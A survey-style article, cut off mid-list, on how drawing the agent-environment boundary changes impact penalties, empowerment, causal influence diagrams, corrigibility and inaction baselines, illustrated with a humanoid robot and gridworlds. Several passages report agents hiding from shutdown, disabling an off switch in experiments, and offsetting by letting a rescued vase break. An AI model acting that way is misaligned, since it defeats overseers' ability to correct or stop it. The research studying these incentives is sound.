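# Where the agent's boundary is drawn in side-effect and impact formalisms

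## What is an agent's boundary, and which safety formalisms rely on one?

In AI research, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and its environment is everything else in the situation. The agent's boundary is the division between the two, which a modeler draws by assigning each variable in the model to one or the other. Much AI safety research depends on that assignment. Impact penalties lower an agent's reward when it changes the world more than its task requires. Work on corrigibility concerns agents that let their overseers correct them or shut them down. Researchers use graphs called causal influence diagrams to work out what an agent has reason to influence.

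Authors usually settle the boundary in a line or two of notation, and for a piece on a game board that is enough. A robot is harder. Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fiatlux*, describe a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, has to climb a stepladder and change a light bulb. A learned controller sends commands to the robot's 53 motorised joints 50 times a second. The commands are target angles. At each joint a motor drive then turns the target into a torque, 200 times a second, by a standard rule:

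torque = K₁ × (target angle − actual angle) − K₂ × (joint velocity)

Here K₁ is a stiffness and K₂ is a damping constant. The target angle is the joint's angle in the standing posture plus a multiple of the command, so a command of zero makes the standing posture the target.

The same robot can have different zero actions depending on whether its motor drive counts as part of the agent or the environment. If the drive is part of the environment, the agent's actions are target angles, and the zero action makes the robot stand. If the drive is part of the agent, the actions are torques, and the zero action makes the robot go limp.

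Engineers of humanoid robots face a physical version of this problem. Cutting the power makes an industrial arm safe, but it makes a balancing humanoid fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a humanoid's safe state is therefore a standstill under active control. For the same reason, *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) treats the emergency stop as a fallback controller that has to keep the robot balanced. Even for an arm, "stop" can mean three things, which Universal Robots' manual page *Stop Categories* lists: cut the power at once, cut it after a controlled halt, or halt and leave the power on.

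Suppose a designer penalises the humanoid for side effects, measured against what would have happened had it done nothing. A humanoid that does nothing holds its posture if its actions are target angles, but collapses onto whatever is below if they are torques. In the second case, an agent that merely keeps its balance has already made a large difference to the world. The designer therefore has to decide whether the drive belongs to the agent or the environment before computing the penalty.

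### Markov decision processes and the usual convention

Most of the formalisms in question build on the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It has five parts:

- a set of states the world can be in;
- a set of actions;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state;
- a reward function, which attaches a number to each state and action;
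- a discount rate γ, usually a little below 1, by which a reward shrinks for every step that the agent has to wait for it.

"Markov" names a condition on the states: each must contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives the probability of each action in each state. A value function gives the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from each state if it follows a particular policy. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018), from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go and recharge. "Search when high, recharge when low" is a policy. So is "always wait", and if waiting brings in one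 can per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the value of always waiting is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. The optimal value of a state is the highest value that any policy achieves from there.

The can-collecting robot also has software for navigating and for moving its gripper. This software is part of the robot, but the model places it in the environment because the learning agent only chooses among searching, waiting and recharging. Sutton and Barto write that the boundary is "typically not the same as the physical boundary" of a body and usually lies further in. Motors, mechanical linkages and sensors count as environment, as do an animal's muscles and skeleton. The computation of the reward is also outside the agent, although it may run on a chip in the robot, because it defines the task and the agent must not be free to rewrite it. Their general rule is that anything the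 agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside it. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its surroundings work and still face a hard problem, as with a Rubik's cube.

Under this rule, the humanoid's motor drive falls outside the agent's boundary. The controller can issue any command in its range, but it cannot freely choose the torque, which also depends on the joint's position and speed and on how much force the motor can exert.

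This rule is circular, because to find out what the agent can change arbitrarily, one must already have said what the agent is. If a designer removed the drive's control rule and let the learned policy write torques directly, the policy would set torques at will. In *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning*, Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023) trained more than 250 agents to reach for targets and push a box with a robot arm, using 13 different sets of actions. In one, the policy output torques directly. In the other 12, a hand-written controller stood between the policy and the joints. They warn that inserting such controllers can "fundamentally change the nature of the problem" and may even break the Markov condition. Learning deteriorated badly when they added to the simulation a limit on how fast commands could change, and they attributed this to a broken Markov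 condition. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) similarly notes that a policy commanding a robot's positions learns in a closed loop with the motor controller, so engineers cannot treat the two independently.

Sutton and Barto acknowledge that their rule allows the boundary to sit in different places for different purposes. One robot may contain several agents, with the decisions of one forming part of the state that another faces. In practice, they say, choosing the states, actions and rewards fixes the boundary. In an exercise, they suggest that a driver's actions could be defined as movements of the pedals and wheel, torques on the tyres, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. They ask the student whether there is a fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free.

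If the only goal is for the robot to learn its task, the choice of boundary matters little as long as learning succeeds. It matters more for a safety measure, which uses quantities in the model as evidence about the world. One such quantity is the optimal value function, and *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that it can differ depending on whether a pre-processing step counts as part of the agent or the environment.

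### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

In a Markov decision process, only states and rewards enter the agent and only actions leave it, wherever the boundary is drawn. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls this arrangement Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Nothing that happens in a Cartesian world can damage the agent or alter how it thinks. The entry's two examples of violations are eating a psychedelic mushroom, which changes how one thinks as well as what one sees, and dropping an anvil on one's own head.

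Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, and she is smaller than the world, so she cannot store a full model of it. She can reason about and alter herself, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her.

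There is a good theory of agents like Alexei. Its best-known form is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. For Emmy, picking an action this way can fail. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will not take some action A, the probability of A is zero. The usual formula for the expected result of taking A divides by that probability, so the result is undefined. Copies raise a different difficulty. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, it is unclear whether one of them should reason as though its decision controls both. Demski and Garrabrant say this depends on "how you draw the boundary around 'yourself'".

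*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes embedded agents that predict their own behaviour as well as their surroundings, and so are uncertain about both. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a variant of AIXI that treats its own actions as products of the same laws as its observations, and reports that it is hard to prove useful results about how well such an agent learns to predict those actions. Such theories cannot yet simply replace the Markov decision process, and the main safety formalisms are about agents like Alexei.

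### Impact penalties

The worry behind impact penalties is that a designer who writes a reward function will leave things out. A robot that earns reward for crossing a room quickly will walk through a vase if nobody thought to mention vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form of the remedy. At each step t the agent receives

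r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

The term r(sₜ, aₜ) is the ordinary task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and sₜ₊₁ is the resulting state. The designer compares sₜ₊₁ to a baseline state s′ₜ₊₁, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure d computes how far apart the two states are, and β sets how heavily that distance counts. With a well-chosen β, the agent walks around the vase, which takes only a few extra steps, but can still break eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

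Everything then hangs on d. A natural first idea is to check whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. Define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps that the agent needs to get from x to y under policy π, and E stands for the average over chance. If γ is 1, R is simply the highest probability with which the agent can ever arrive. One could use 1 − R(s; s′) as the deviation, but it reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so a robot that has broken one vase has no further reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose relative reachability:

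RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x. Each term is the reachability of x from the baseline minus its reachability now, and the "max(…, 0)" sets the term to zero if x has become easier to reach. The result is the average loss of reachability.

A toy case shows the difference. A robot can stand in either of two spots in a room with two vases, each whole or broken, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The robot can move freely and break vases but not mend them, and γ is 1. From the baseline, where both vases are whole, it can reach all 8 states. After breaking one vase it can reach 4, so the deviation is 4/8, or 0.5. After breaking both it can reach 2, so the deviation is 6/8, or 0.75. The simpler measure gives 1 in both cases.

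A related measure replaces "can the agent get there?" with "how much reward could it collect?" Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, choose a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need have no connection with the task. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, with n such functions r₁ to rₙ, the deviation is

AU(s; s′) = (1/n) · Σᵢ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|

where Vᵢ(s) is the attainable utility of state s under rᵢ: the maximum, over all policies, of the discounted total of rᵢ that the agent could collect from s onwards. Take a single vase, γ = 0.9, and two auxiliary functions, one that pays 1 per step while the vase is whole and one that pays 1 per step for standing in a certain spot. Breaking the vase lowers the first attainable utility from 10 to 0 and leaves the second as it was, so AU is 5. In the original version, Turner and colleagues compare the value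 of the chosen action with the value of a no-op, an action by which the agent does nothing, and divide the result by a scaling term.

The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses, so an agent is penalised even for becoming more capable. Turner and colleagues explain this with the example of shutdown. An agent that hides from people trying to switch it off keeps all its attainable utilities high, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. They tested the idea in small gridworlds with randomly generated auxiliary functions. Five functions were enough, far fewer than one might expect to need before one happened to resemble "avoid side effects".

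*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts the method to the supervision of AI systems. It notes that the original method requires computing an optimal value function for every auxiliary reward, and offers no principled way to set the penalty's weight and no guarantee about how often things go wrong.

Both measures take a maximum over the policies of one particular agent. Breaking the vase raises the penalty because this robot can no longer bring about a state with a whole vase. If the robot could mend vases, the same breakage would add much less to the penalty. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) call such measures indexical, meaning that they express a difference between two worlds as a difference in what the agent could do in them. Changing what counts as part of the agent can therefore change the measured impact even if the world stays the same.

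### Causal influence diagrams

Impact penalties are meant to change what an agent does, while causal influence diagrams are used to predict what it will have reason to do. These diagrams build on Judea Pearl's theory of causation. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that determines its value from its direct causes and a random term. An intervention on a variable X, written do(X = x), replaces X's function with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. A milder intervention replaces X's function with a different function.

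*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a system that recommends posts to a user. The posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together affect how often the user clicks. Suppose the system picks posts to suit its estimate of the user's opinions. Observing that it picked political posts then gives evidence about what the user already believed. Setting the posts to political by intervention gives no such evidence, because it cuts the arrow into the posts in the causal diagram and leaves only the effect of the posts themselves. To isolate the influence that runs through opinions alone, one can ask how many clicks the usual posts would get if some other post had shaped the user's opinions.

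A causal influence diagram is a graph of such a model, with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. Each variable is labelled as a decision, utility or chance variable. The agent sets the decision variables and tries to maximise the utility variables, which have no effects of their own in the graph. The rest are chance variables, which Everitt and colleagues call structure nodes. An arrow into a decision variable, called an information link, shows what the agent can observe when it chooses.

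Unlike the other variables, a decision variable has no function until someone supplies a policy. The diagram then becomes an ordinary causal model, in which every variable has a function. The only difference between agent and environment is therefore which functions the modeller has left blank. One can tell from the finished graph whether the agent might have an instrumental control incentive on a variable, which requires a path from the decision through that variable to the utility.

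The humanoid's diagram would contain a chain from target angle to torque to posture to reward. If the target angle is labeled as the decision, torque is a chance variable that the agent might have reason to control. If torque is labeled as the decision instead, the question of whether the agent has reason to control it no longer arises, because controlling torque is what the agent does.

### Corrigibility

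*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, even though almost any goal gives an agent reason to resist. The paper adds that the agent must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should repair or at least report broken safety measures, and may build new agents only if they are corrigible too.

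Soares and colleagues' formal model covers a narrower problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. Some of the possible final actions count as shutting down, and they assume that the programmers have already marked which ones. They admit that defining safe shutdown well is itself a hard problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) loosens the set-up by replacing the button with requests for shutdown and allowing different requirements in different circumstances. In the 2015 model, shutdown is one of the agent's own actions. If the humanoid's learned controller has halted but the motor drives still hold its joints, whether the agent has shut down depends on whether the drives were part of it.

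### Where the boundary enters

These formalisms share little mathematics beyond the idea of an agent that chooses, but the agent's boundary enters them at the same few places. For the humanoid on its ladder, those places are as follows.

| Where the boundary enters | Motor drives in the environment | Motor drives in the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action set | Target angles for 53 joints, 50 times a second | Torques on 53 joints, 200 times a second |
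| No-op | Hold the standing posture | Apply no torque and go limp |
| Maximum over policies, inside a value function | The best result that any series of target angles can bring about | The best result that any series of torques can bring about |
| Label of "decision" in a causal diagram | On the target angles, with torque as a chance variable | On the torques |

The action set is the most visible of the four, and researchers have paid attention to it. Turner and colleagues reject an alternative measure called empowerment, which scores an agent by how much information its actions carry about its future observations, partly because the score is too sensitive to how the actions are encoded. Renaming the actions does not change their own penalty. Adding or removing an action that makes new results possible does change it, because the maximum in each attainable utility is then taken over a different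 set of policies. That maximum is the easiest of the four to overlook. A designer who writes "max over π" has already decided whose policies π stands for, usually without stating where the agent ends.

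## Does redrawing the boundary change an agent's values and powers?

Programs that learn to play Atari games usually shrink each screen before feeding it to a neural network. Jiang points out that one can treat the shrinking as the first thing the agent does or the last thing the environment does. The pixels, the network and the play are the same either way, but the optimal value function changes. This function, Q*(s, a), gives the optimal value of taking action a in state s. If the shrinking belongs to the environment, s is the shrunken screen, and Q* has a single value for each action across all the full-size screens that may shrink to it. If the shrinking belongs to the agent, s is the full-size screen, and each can have its own value.

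Researchers do not always put such a step clearly on one side of the boundary. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) includes a fixed filter on observations among the three things that characterise a limited agent, but assigns the camera to the environment.

### One learner, two guarantees

Jiang's smallest example is a contextual bandit, a one-step decision problem in which the agent observes a context, acts and receives a reward. The two contexts, A and B, are equally likely. The only available action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner has a single candidate reward function, which predicts 0.5 in both contexts.

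If the same problem is described without the distinction between A and B, there is one context and one action, and the reward is 1 or 0 at random. The learner's candidate still predicts 0.5. All the learner's calculations stay the same because the candidate never distinguished the contexts.

A standard theorem about such learners nevertheless gives different results for the two descriptions. It guarantees that

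v ≥ v* − 2√(C(ε + ε′))

where v is the average reward that the learned policy earns and v* is the best possible average, here 0.5. C reflects how well the data cover the available actions, and is 1 because there is only one. The error ε comes from limited data, and is 0 if data are unlimited. The last term, ε′, is the average squared gap between Q* and the closest function that the learner can represent.

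With one context, Q* is 0.5, the gap is zero and the guarantee is 0.5. With two contexts, Q* is 1 in A and 0 in B. The prediction is off by 0.5 each time, so ε′ is 0.25 and the guarantee falls to 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. No reward is negative, so this guarantee is trivially true. The learner earns 0.5 on average under both descriptions because it has only one available action.

Jiang proves that data cannot, in general, show which description is right. A reward that looks random may be random, or it may depend in a fixed way on contexts so finely divided that none recurs in the data. Sampling the same context twice would distinguish these cases, but that requires resetting the world to an earlier state, and what counts as the same state depends on where the boundary is drawn.

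### What does not change

Jiang's list of boundary-dependent quantities includes the value functions of particular policies, the optimal value function, the optimal policy, and v*. It omits one important quantity, the expected return of a fixed policy from the problem's usual starting conditions. That can be estimated by running the policy many times and averaging the rewards, without specifying the states.

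An analysis is boundary-invariant if its assumptions and its definition of the optimum refer to states and actions only through the values of the learner's candidate functions, averaged over data that arise naturally. The condition is sufficient because a candidate function returns the same number on a given data point whatever one calls the state.

An analysis depends on the boundary again if it introduces an extra function that equals 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere, averages over a distribution concentrated on one state, or uses v* as the benchmark. Jiang instead compares the learner with a policy based on one of its own candidates, provided that this candidate predicts rewards correctly on average and that minimising squared error would find it. In the bandit, the constant 0.5 qualifies, and the guarantee is 0.5 under both descriptions. Jiang concedes that the condition is not perfectly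 rigorous, and does not want researchers to abandon boundary-dependent analyses, which are mathematically easier.

At one extreme, a modeller can put the seeds of every future random event into the state. All transitions then become deterministic, and Q* becomes the value for an agent that knows every random outcome in advance. Planning programs often do this when they save a simulator's memory, including its random number generator, and restore it to try out different moves. The values they compute are for an agent that knows the outcomes in advance, but the system that has to act on those values usually cannot observe the generator.

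Redrawing the boundary can change which policy is best. In one example, a game ends with a reward of 1 with probability p, where p is at least 0.5 and depends on how the agent has played. In a rewritten version, the world ends in state A with probability p and otherwise in state B, and the agent earns 1 by naming the state correctly. An agent that cannot tell the states apart should always name A. It earns the reward with probability p, as before, so it should play to raise p. An agent that can tell them apart always earns the reward, so it has no reason to raise p. Jiang concludes that demonstrations from the second agent can be useless for training the first.

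This directly affects impact penalties, because attainable utility is an optimal value. Suppose one move in this game raises p from 0.6 to 0.9. The attainable utility of winning rises by 0.3 for the agent that cannot tell A from B, and stays at 1 for the agent that can. A penalty on changes in attainable utility would therefore penalize the move only for the agent that cannot tell A from B.

### Empowerment and the slipping wheel

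Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce empowerment, the measure that Turner and colleagues rejected. It is meant to capture how many options an agent has, whatever its goals, and it comes from information theory. The entropy of a variable X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and expresses uncertainty in bits; a fair coin has 1 bit. The mutual information I(S′; A) is the entropy of the later state S′ minus the entropy that remains once one knows the action A. Empowerment in state s is the largest value that this can take, over all ways of choosing the action at random:

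E(s) = max over p(a) of I(S′; A | S = s)

This maximum is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to the later state (in Salge and colleagues' version, to the agent's later sensor readings). If each action has only one possible outcome, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes.

Suppose that a robot can roll one place to the left or right. One time in four its wheel slips, and it ends up on the opposite side from the one commanded. If the action is the command, the best the robot can do is to choose left and right equally often. The entropy of its position is then 1 bit. Once one knows the command, an uncertainty of H(0.25) remains, which is

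−0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75 ≈ 0.81 bits

so the empowerment is about 0.19 bits. If the action is instead the movement that the wheel actually makes, position follows from action with certainty and the empowerment is 1 bit. The wheel is no less slippery than before. The extra 0.81 bits are the randomness of the slip, which the second description credits to the agent.

When commands affect the outcome only through the movement, the capacity measured from the movement is at least as large as the capacity measured from the command. Moving the boundary outwards along such a chain can therefore make an agent look more powerful, but never less.

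One objection to the second description is that the robot does not choose when its wheel slips. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) gives a clearer case of this problem, the "schedule trap", in which an outside schedule sets the next state of a toy world and the agent's actions have no effect. Empowerment is 0 bits if the schedule is treated as part of the state and 1 bit if it is treated as the agent's action. Tsiokos therefore requires that an action variable be controllable. This rules out the schedule, but it helps less with a machine made of several controllers. If a traction controller corrects slips before they affect the robot's position, the wheel and that controller together can control the movement, but the planner that issues commands cannot. The requirement leaves open the original question of whether to count the controller as part of the agent.

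Empowerment also depends on what the agent's sensors detect. Salge and colleagues describe a grid world with a box that the agent can push. If the sensors detect only the agent's own position, every place has the same empowerment. If they also detect the box's position, empowerment is higher near the box, even though the agent can do the same things as before.

Memory has a more drastic effect. In a ten-by-ten maze where an agent can step in four directions or stay put, its empowerment over five steps ranges from 3.46 bits (about 11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (about 46). If the sensors also record every past move, each of the 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of five moves produces a different reading, so every cell scores about 11.6 bits and the measure no longer distinguishes a dead end from a crossroads. Someone else's record can have the same effect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016)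 observes that an agent has maximal empowerment if a bystander writes down everything it does and the notes count as part of the later state.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) notes that swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent, so the mathematics does not determine which side of the channel is the agent's. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, accordingly treat empowerment as a property of the interface between a body and its surroundings, regardless of which controller is running. They propose a measure of empowerment per joule, and ask anyone who reports it to state the boundary used for counting energy, the assumed noise, the time horizon and any do-nothing action used as a reference.

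### Influence over one object

Empowerment lumps the whole later state together. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to know when a robot arm can affect a particular object. Their measure, causal action influence, is

Cⱼ(s) = I(S′ⱼ; A | S = s)

where S′ⱼ is the next state of object j. They do not search for the best distribution over actions, but give every action the same probability. The result is therefore easier to compute than one-step empowerment and never exceeds it.

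The measure describes the situation rather than the action taken. An arm moving away from a nearby object still has influence over it, because another action would have touched it. In a simulated pick-and-place task, Seitzer and colleagues estimated the measure with a neural network and used it to detect when the arm could affect the object. Their estimate scored 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a contact-based baseline scored 0.79.

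For the slipping wheel, causal action influence gives the same two answers as empowerment, 0.19 bits and 1 bit, because equal action probabilities happen to be optimal there. The two measures differ if the robot has a second button that does the same as "left". Choosing among the three buttons with equal probability then sends the robot left more often than right, and the influence of the command drops to about 0.17 bits. Empowerment stays at 0.19 bits because the maximisation can assign the spare button zero probability.

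The answer to whether influence is zero is more robust. Seitzer and colleagues prove that it is the same however the agent chooses its actions, as long as each action has some chance of being chosen. But the proof assumes a fixed set of actions. Suppose an arm knocks over a cup after swinging towards it too fast for its motors to stop it within one time step. If the action is the motor torque, the cup's next position is the same for every action, so the agent has no influence over the cup. If the action is the arm's velocity, some actions hit the cup and others miss, so the agent has influence.

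### When the description becomes part of the objective

So far, redrawing the boundary has changed only numbers that an observer calculates. Jiang's learner earned 0.5 under both descriptions, and the wheel slipped as often as before. Redescribing a fixed algorithm doesn't change its behavior, but redrawing the boundary can do so once a designer feeds one of these numbers back into the agent's reward.

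*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* considers subtracting a robot's empowerment from its reward, since a cleaning robot should perhaps not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it has no plan to spill it. The paper explains that this fails as it stands, because a button that cuts the power to a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment, and because a robot might smash a vase to remove its option of smashing it later. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising only a loss of empowerment relative to a baseline, and expected this to miss some side effects. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) objects that empowerment can jump when the time horizon, an arbitrary choice, is changed.

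The boundary adds another difficulty. Suppose the robot with the slipping wheel can cross a room by either of two lanes. The wheel never slips in the dry lane, where crossing earns a reward of 1. It slips one time in four in the wet lane, where crossing earns 0.7. The designer subtracts from the reward half the robot's empowerment in the lane it takes.

| What counts as the action | Dry lane | Wet lane | Lane the robot takes |
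| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The command | 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.19 ≈ 0.61 | Wet |
| The movement of the wheel | 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.7 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.20 | Dry |

The floor, the wheel and the task reward are the same in both rows, but the robot behaves differently. In the first row it prefers the lane where it has less control over itself, which is not what the designer wanted from a safety penalty. The choice of row matters when the designer specifies the set of actions from which the program will compute the penalty. Once the program is written, it is a fixed algorithm again, and later observers can redescribe it without affecting the robot.

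The same holds if the designer wants to increase someone's power. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that a robot maximising a person's empowerment may choose an interface with many irrelevant controls over one that would let the person attain every goal they might have. The paper compares empowerment with a measure based on the probability that the person would attain each of a list of goals if they were pursuing it.

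The probability that a person achieves a given goal depends less on the boundary. If a person wants the wheeled robot to go left and presses "left", it goes left with probability 0.75, whether the modeller calls the command or the movement the action. This holds as long as the modeller keeps the person's behaviour fixed and does not assume that they can choose the movement directly. The probability is then the return of a fixed policy, which Jiang found does not depend on the boundary. To calculate it, someone must supply the list of goals and a model of how the person would pursue them.

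When an agent learns, its boundary may not stay where the designer put it. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the line between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that an advanced system might do better by changing the features it uses to represent the world, and that its designers would then have no control over how fine-grained those features are. If the program computes its penalty from the agent's current actions and features, the agent's objective changes as it learns, even if nobody edits the reward.

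## What counts as the agent doing nothing?

An impact penalty is based on the distance between the current state of the world and a baseline. Krakovna et al. and Turner et al. compare three baselines, two of which require the designer to define what it means for the agent to do nothing.

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, s₀, which does not require a no-op. But the agent is then penalized for every change since the start, including changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. It can reduce the penalty by stopping other people from carrying out their ordinary activities. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

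The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The clock's hands move in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for their movement. But this baseline causes a different problem when the agent's task is to prevent something. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, and the vase would otherwise have fallen off the end and broken. As long as the vase is whole, the world differs from the baseline and the robot is penalized. Once it has collected its reward, the robot can return the world to the baseline by putting the vase back on the belt to fall and break, which is known as offsetting.

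Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove that incentive. This baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its last one. The robot receives the penalty for the rescue only once, at the same step as it earns the reward. After that, the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so destroying it would add another penalty.

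Turner and colleagues link each baseline to an assumption about how the world comes to suit the people in it. A designer who uses the starting state assumes that things were in good order when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline fits a world where processes already under way, such as people doing their jobs, will put things in order if left undisturbed. Stepwise inaction fits a world where those processes keep adjusting to whatever the agent does.

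### Effects that arrive late

A one-step comparison misses delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, the vase is also on the belt in the stepwise baseline and breaks there too, so the robot is never penalized for the breakage.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. The designer computes one rollout from the present state and another from the baseline state, and compares them. In the rollout from the present state the vase breaks, and in the other it stays safe. Turner and colleagues compare the rollouts at a single later step, which is easy to compute but misses whatever happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step. In their deviation measures they replace the value V of a state with a rollout value:

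RV(u₀) = (1 − γ) · (V(u₀) + γV(u₁) + γ²V(u₂) + …)

Here u₀ is the state to be evaluated, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the states that follow it while the agent does nothing. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1.

Rollouts also correct an oddity in attainable utility. Without them, the no-op lasts only one step, and the formula assumes that the agent acts optimally from then on. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Its only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step that it stays on. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it immediately barely changes its attainable utility, and the penalty is only 1. Comparing with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount rate of 0.996 that they used. In their experiments, the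 agent without rollouts failed the off-switch test for this reason.

Rollouts leave another problem unsolved. Suppose an agent driving a car speeds up towards a crossing where the light is red and a pedestrian is in the road. If the agent does nothing more, the car will hit the pedestrian, and a penalty with rollouts is applied for this collision at the moment of acceleration. After that, the collision is part of the stepwise baseline. Braking does not cancel that penalty and even counts as a new impact, because it changes what would have happened by default. The agent therefore has no reason left to avoid the collision.

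So an agent should undo some of its effects. Naiff and Goel give the example of a robot that opens the front door to fetch groceries and should close it afterwards. They worry more about an agent reversing changes it made long ago, since people may have made plans that depend on those changes. One way to get the useful kind of offsetting is to return to the plain inaction baseline and change the task reward. If the robot earns its reward at every step at which the vase is safe, not just once for the rescue, it stops earning the reward when it puts the vase back on the belt.

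### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested these incentives in gridworlds small enough for the agent to store its estimates in a table with one entry for each state and action. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. For every combination of baseline and deviation measure, they tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best one. They averaged the results over 20 runs and scaled them from 0 for undesired behaviour to 1 for desired behaviour.

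In the sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. In the vase environment, it earns 50 for taking a vase off a belt and then has the rest of a 20-step episode to put it back. In the third environment, taken from Turner and colleagues, an off switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables the switch. The results below use relative reachability as the deviation measure.

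| Environment | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sushi | Score 0: takes the dish off the belt | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase | Leaves the vase safe | Score 0 with discounting: puts the vase back | Leaves the vase safe |
| Off switch | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch if only losses count | Not tested |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi environment and 0.98 in the vase environment, so a penalty with a badly chosen baseline did worse than no penalty. The results for attainable utility were much the same. A fourth environment tested the deviation measures instead. In it, the agent has to push a box out of its way without wedging it in a corner. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline, while a simpler measure, which checks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, scored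 0.

One exception was relative reachability without discounting and with only losses counted, which avoided offsetting even under the inaction baseline. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent loses no options and has nothing to offset. By contrast, the agent left the off-switch alone once gains counted too, as one would expect from Turner and colleagues' argument for penalising gains. This did not carry over to another environment, in which an interruption left the agent stuck on its square instead of ending the episode. Krakovna and colleagues had no results for stepwise inaction here because their way of computing rollouts assumes a deterministic world.

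These results are good evidence that the incentives exist, since the environments contain little else that could explain the behaviour. We learn much less from them about the no-op. Turner and colleagues' agent has five actions: up, down, left, right and nothing. It occupies one square and has no parts, so doing nothing can only mean staying where it is. Krakovna and colleagues also used a perfect model of the environment to work out what doing nothing would lead to, and Turner and colleagues gave their planning agents such a model.

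### Three definitions of inaction

Krakovna and colleagues mention three ways to define inaction:

- **Never deployed.** They attribute this definition to Armstrong and Levinstein, who in a 2017 paper compared the actual world with one in which nobody ever turned the AI system on.
- **Always choosing the no-op.** This is the definition Krakovna and colleagues use for their inaction baseline. For a system that outputs text, Naiff and Goel suggest that the no-op could be an empty string.
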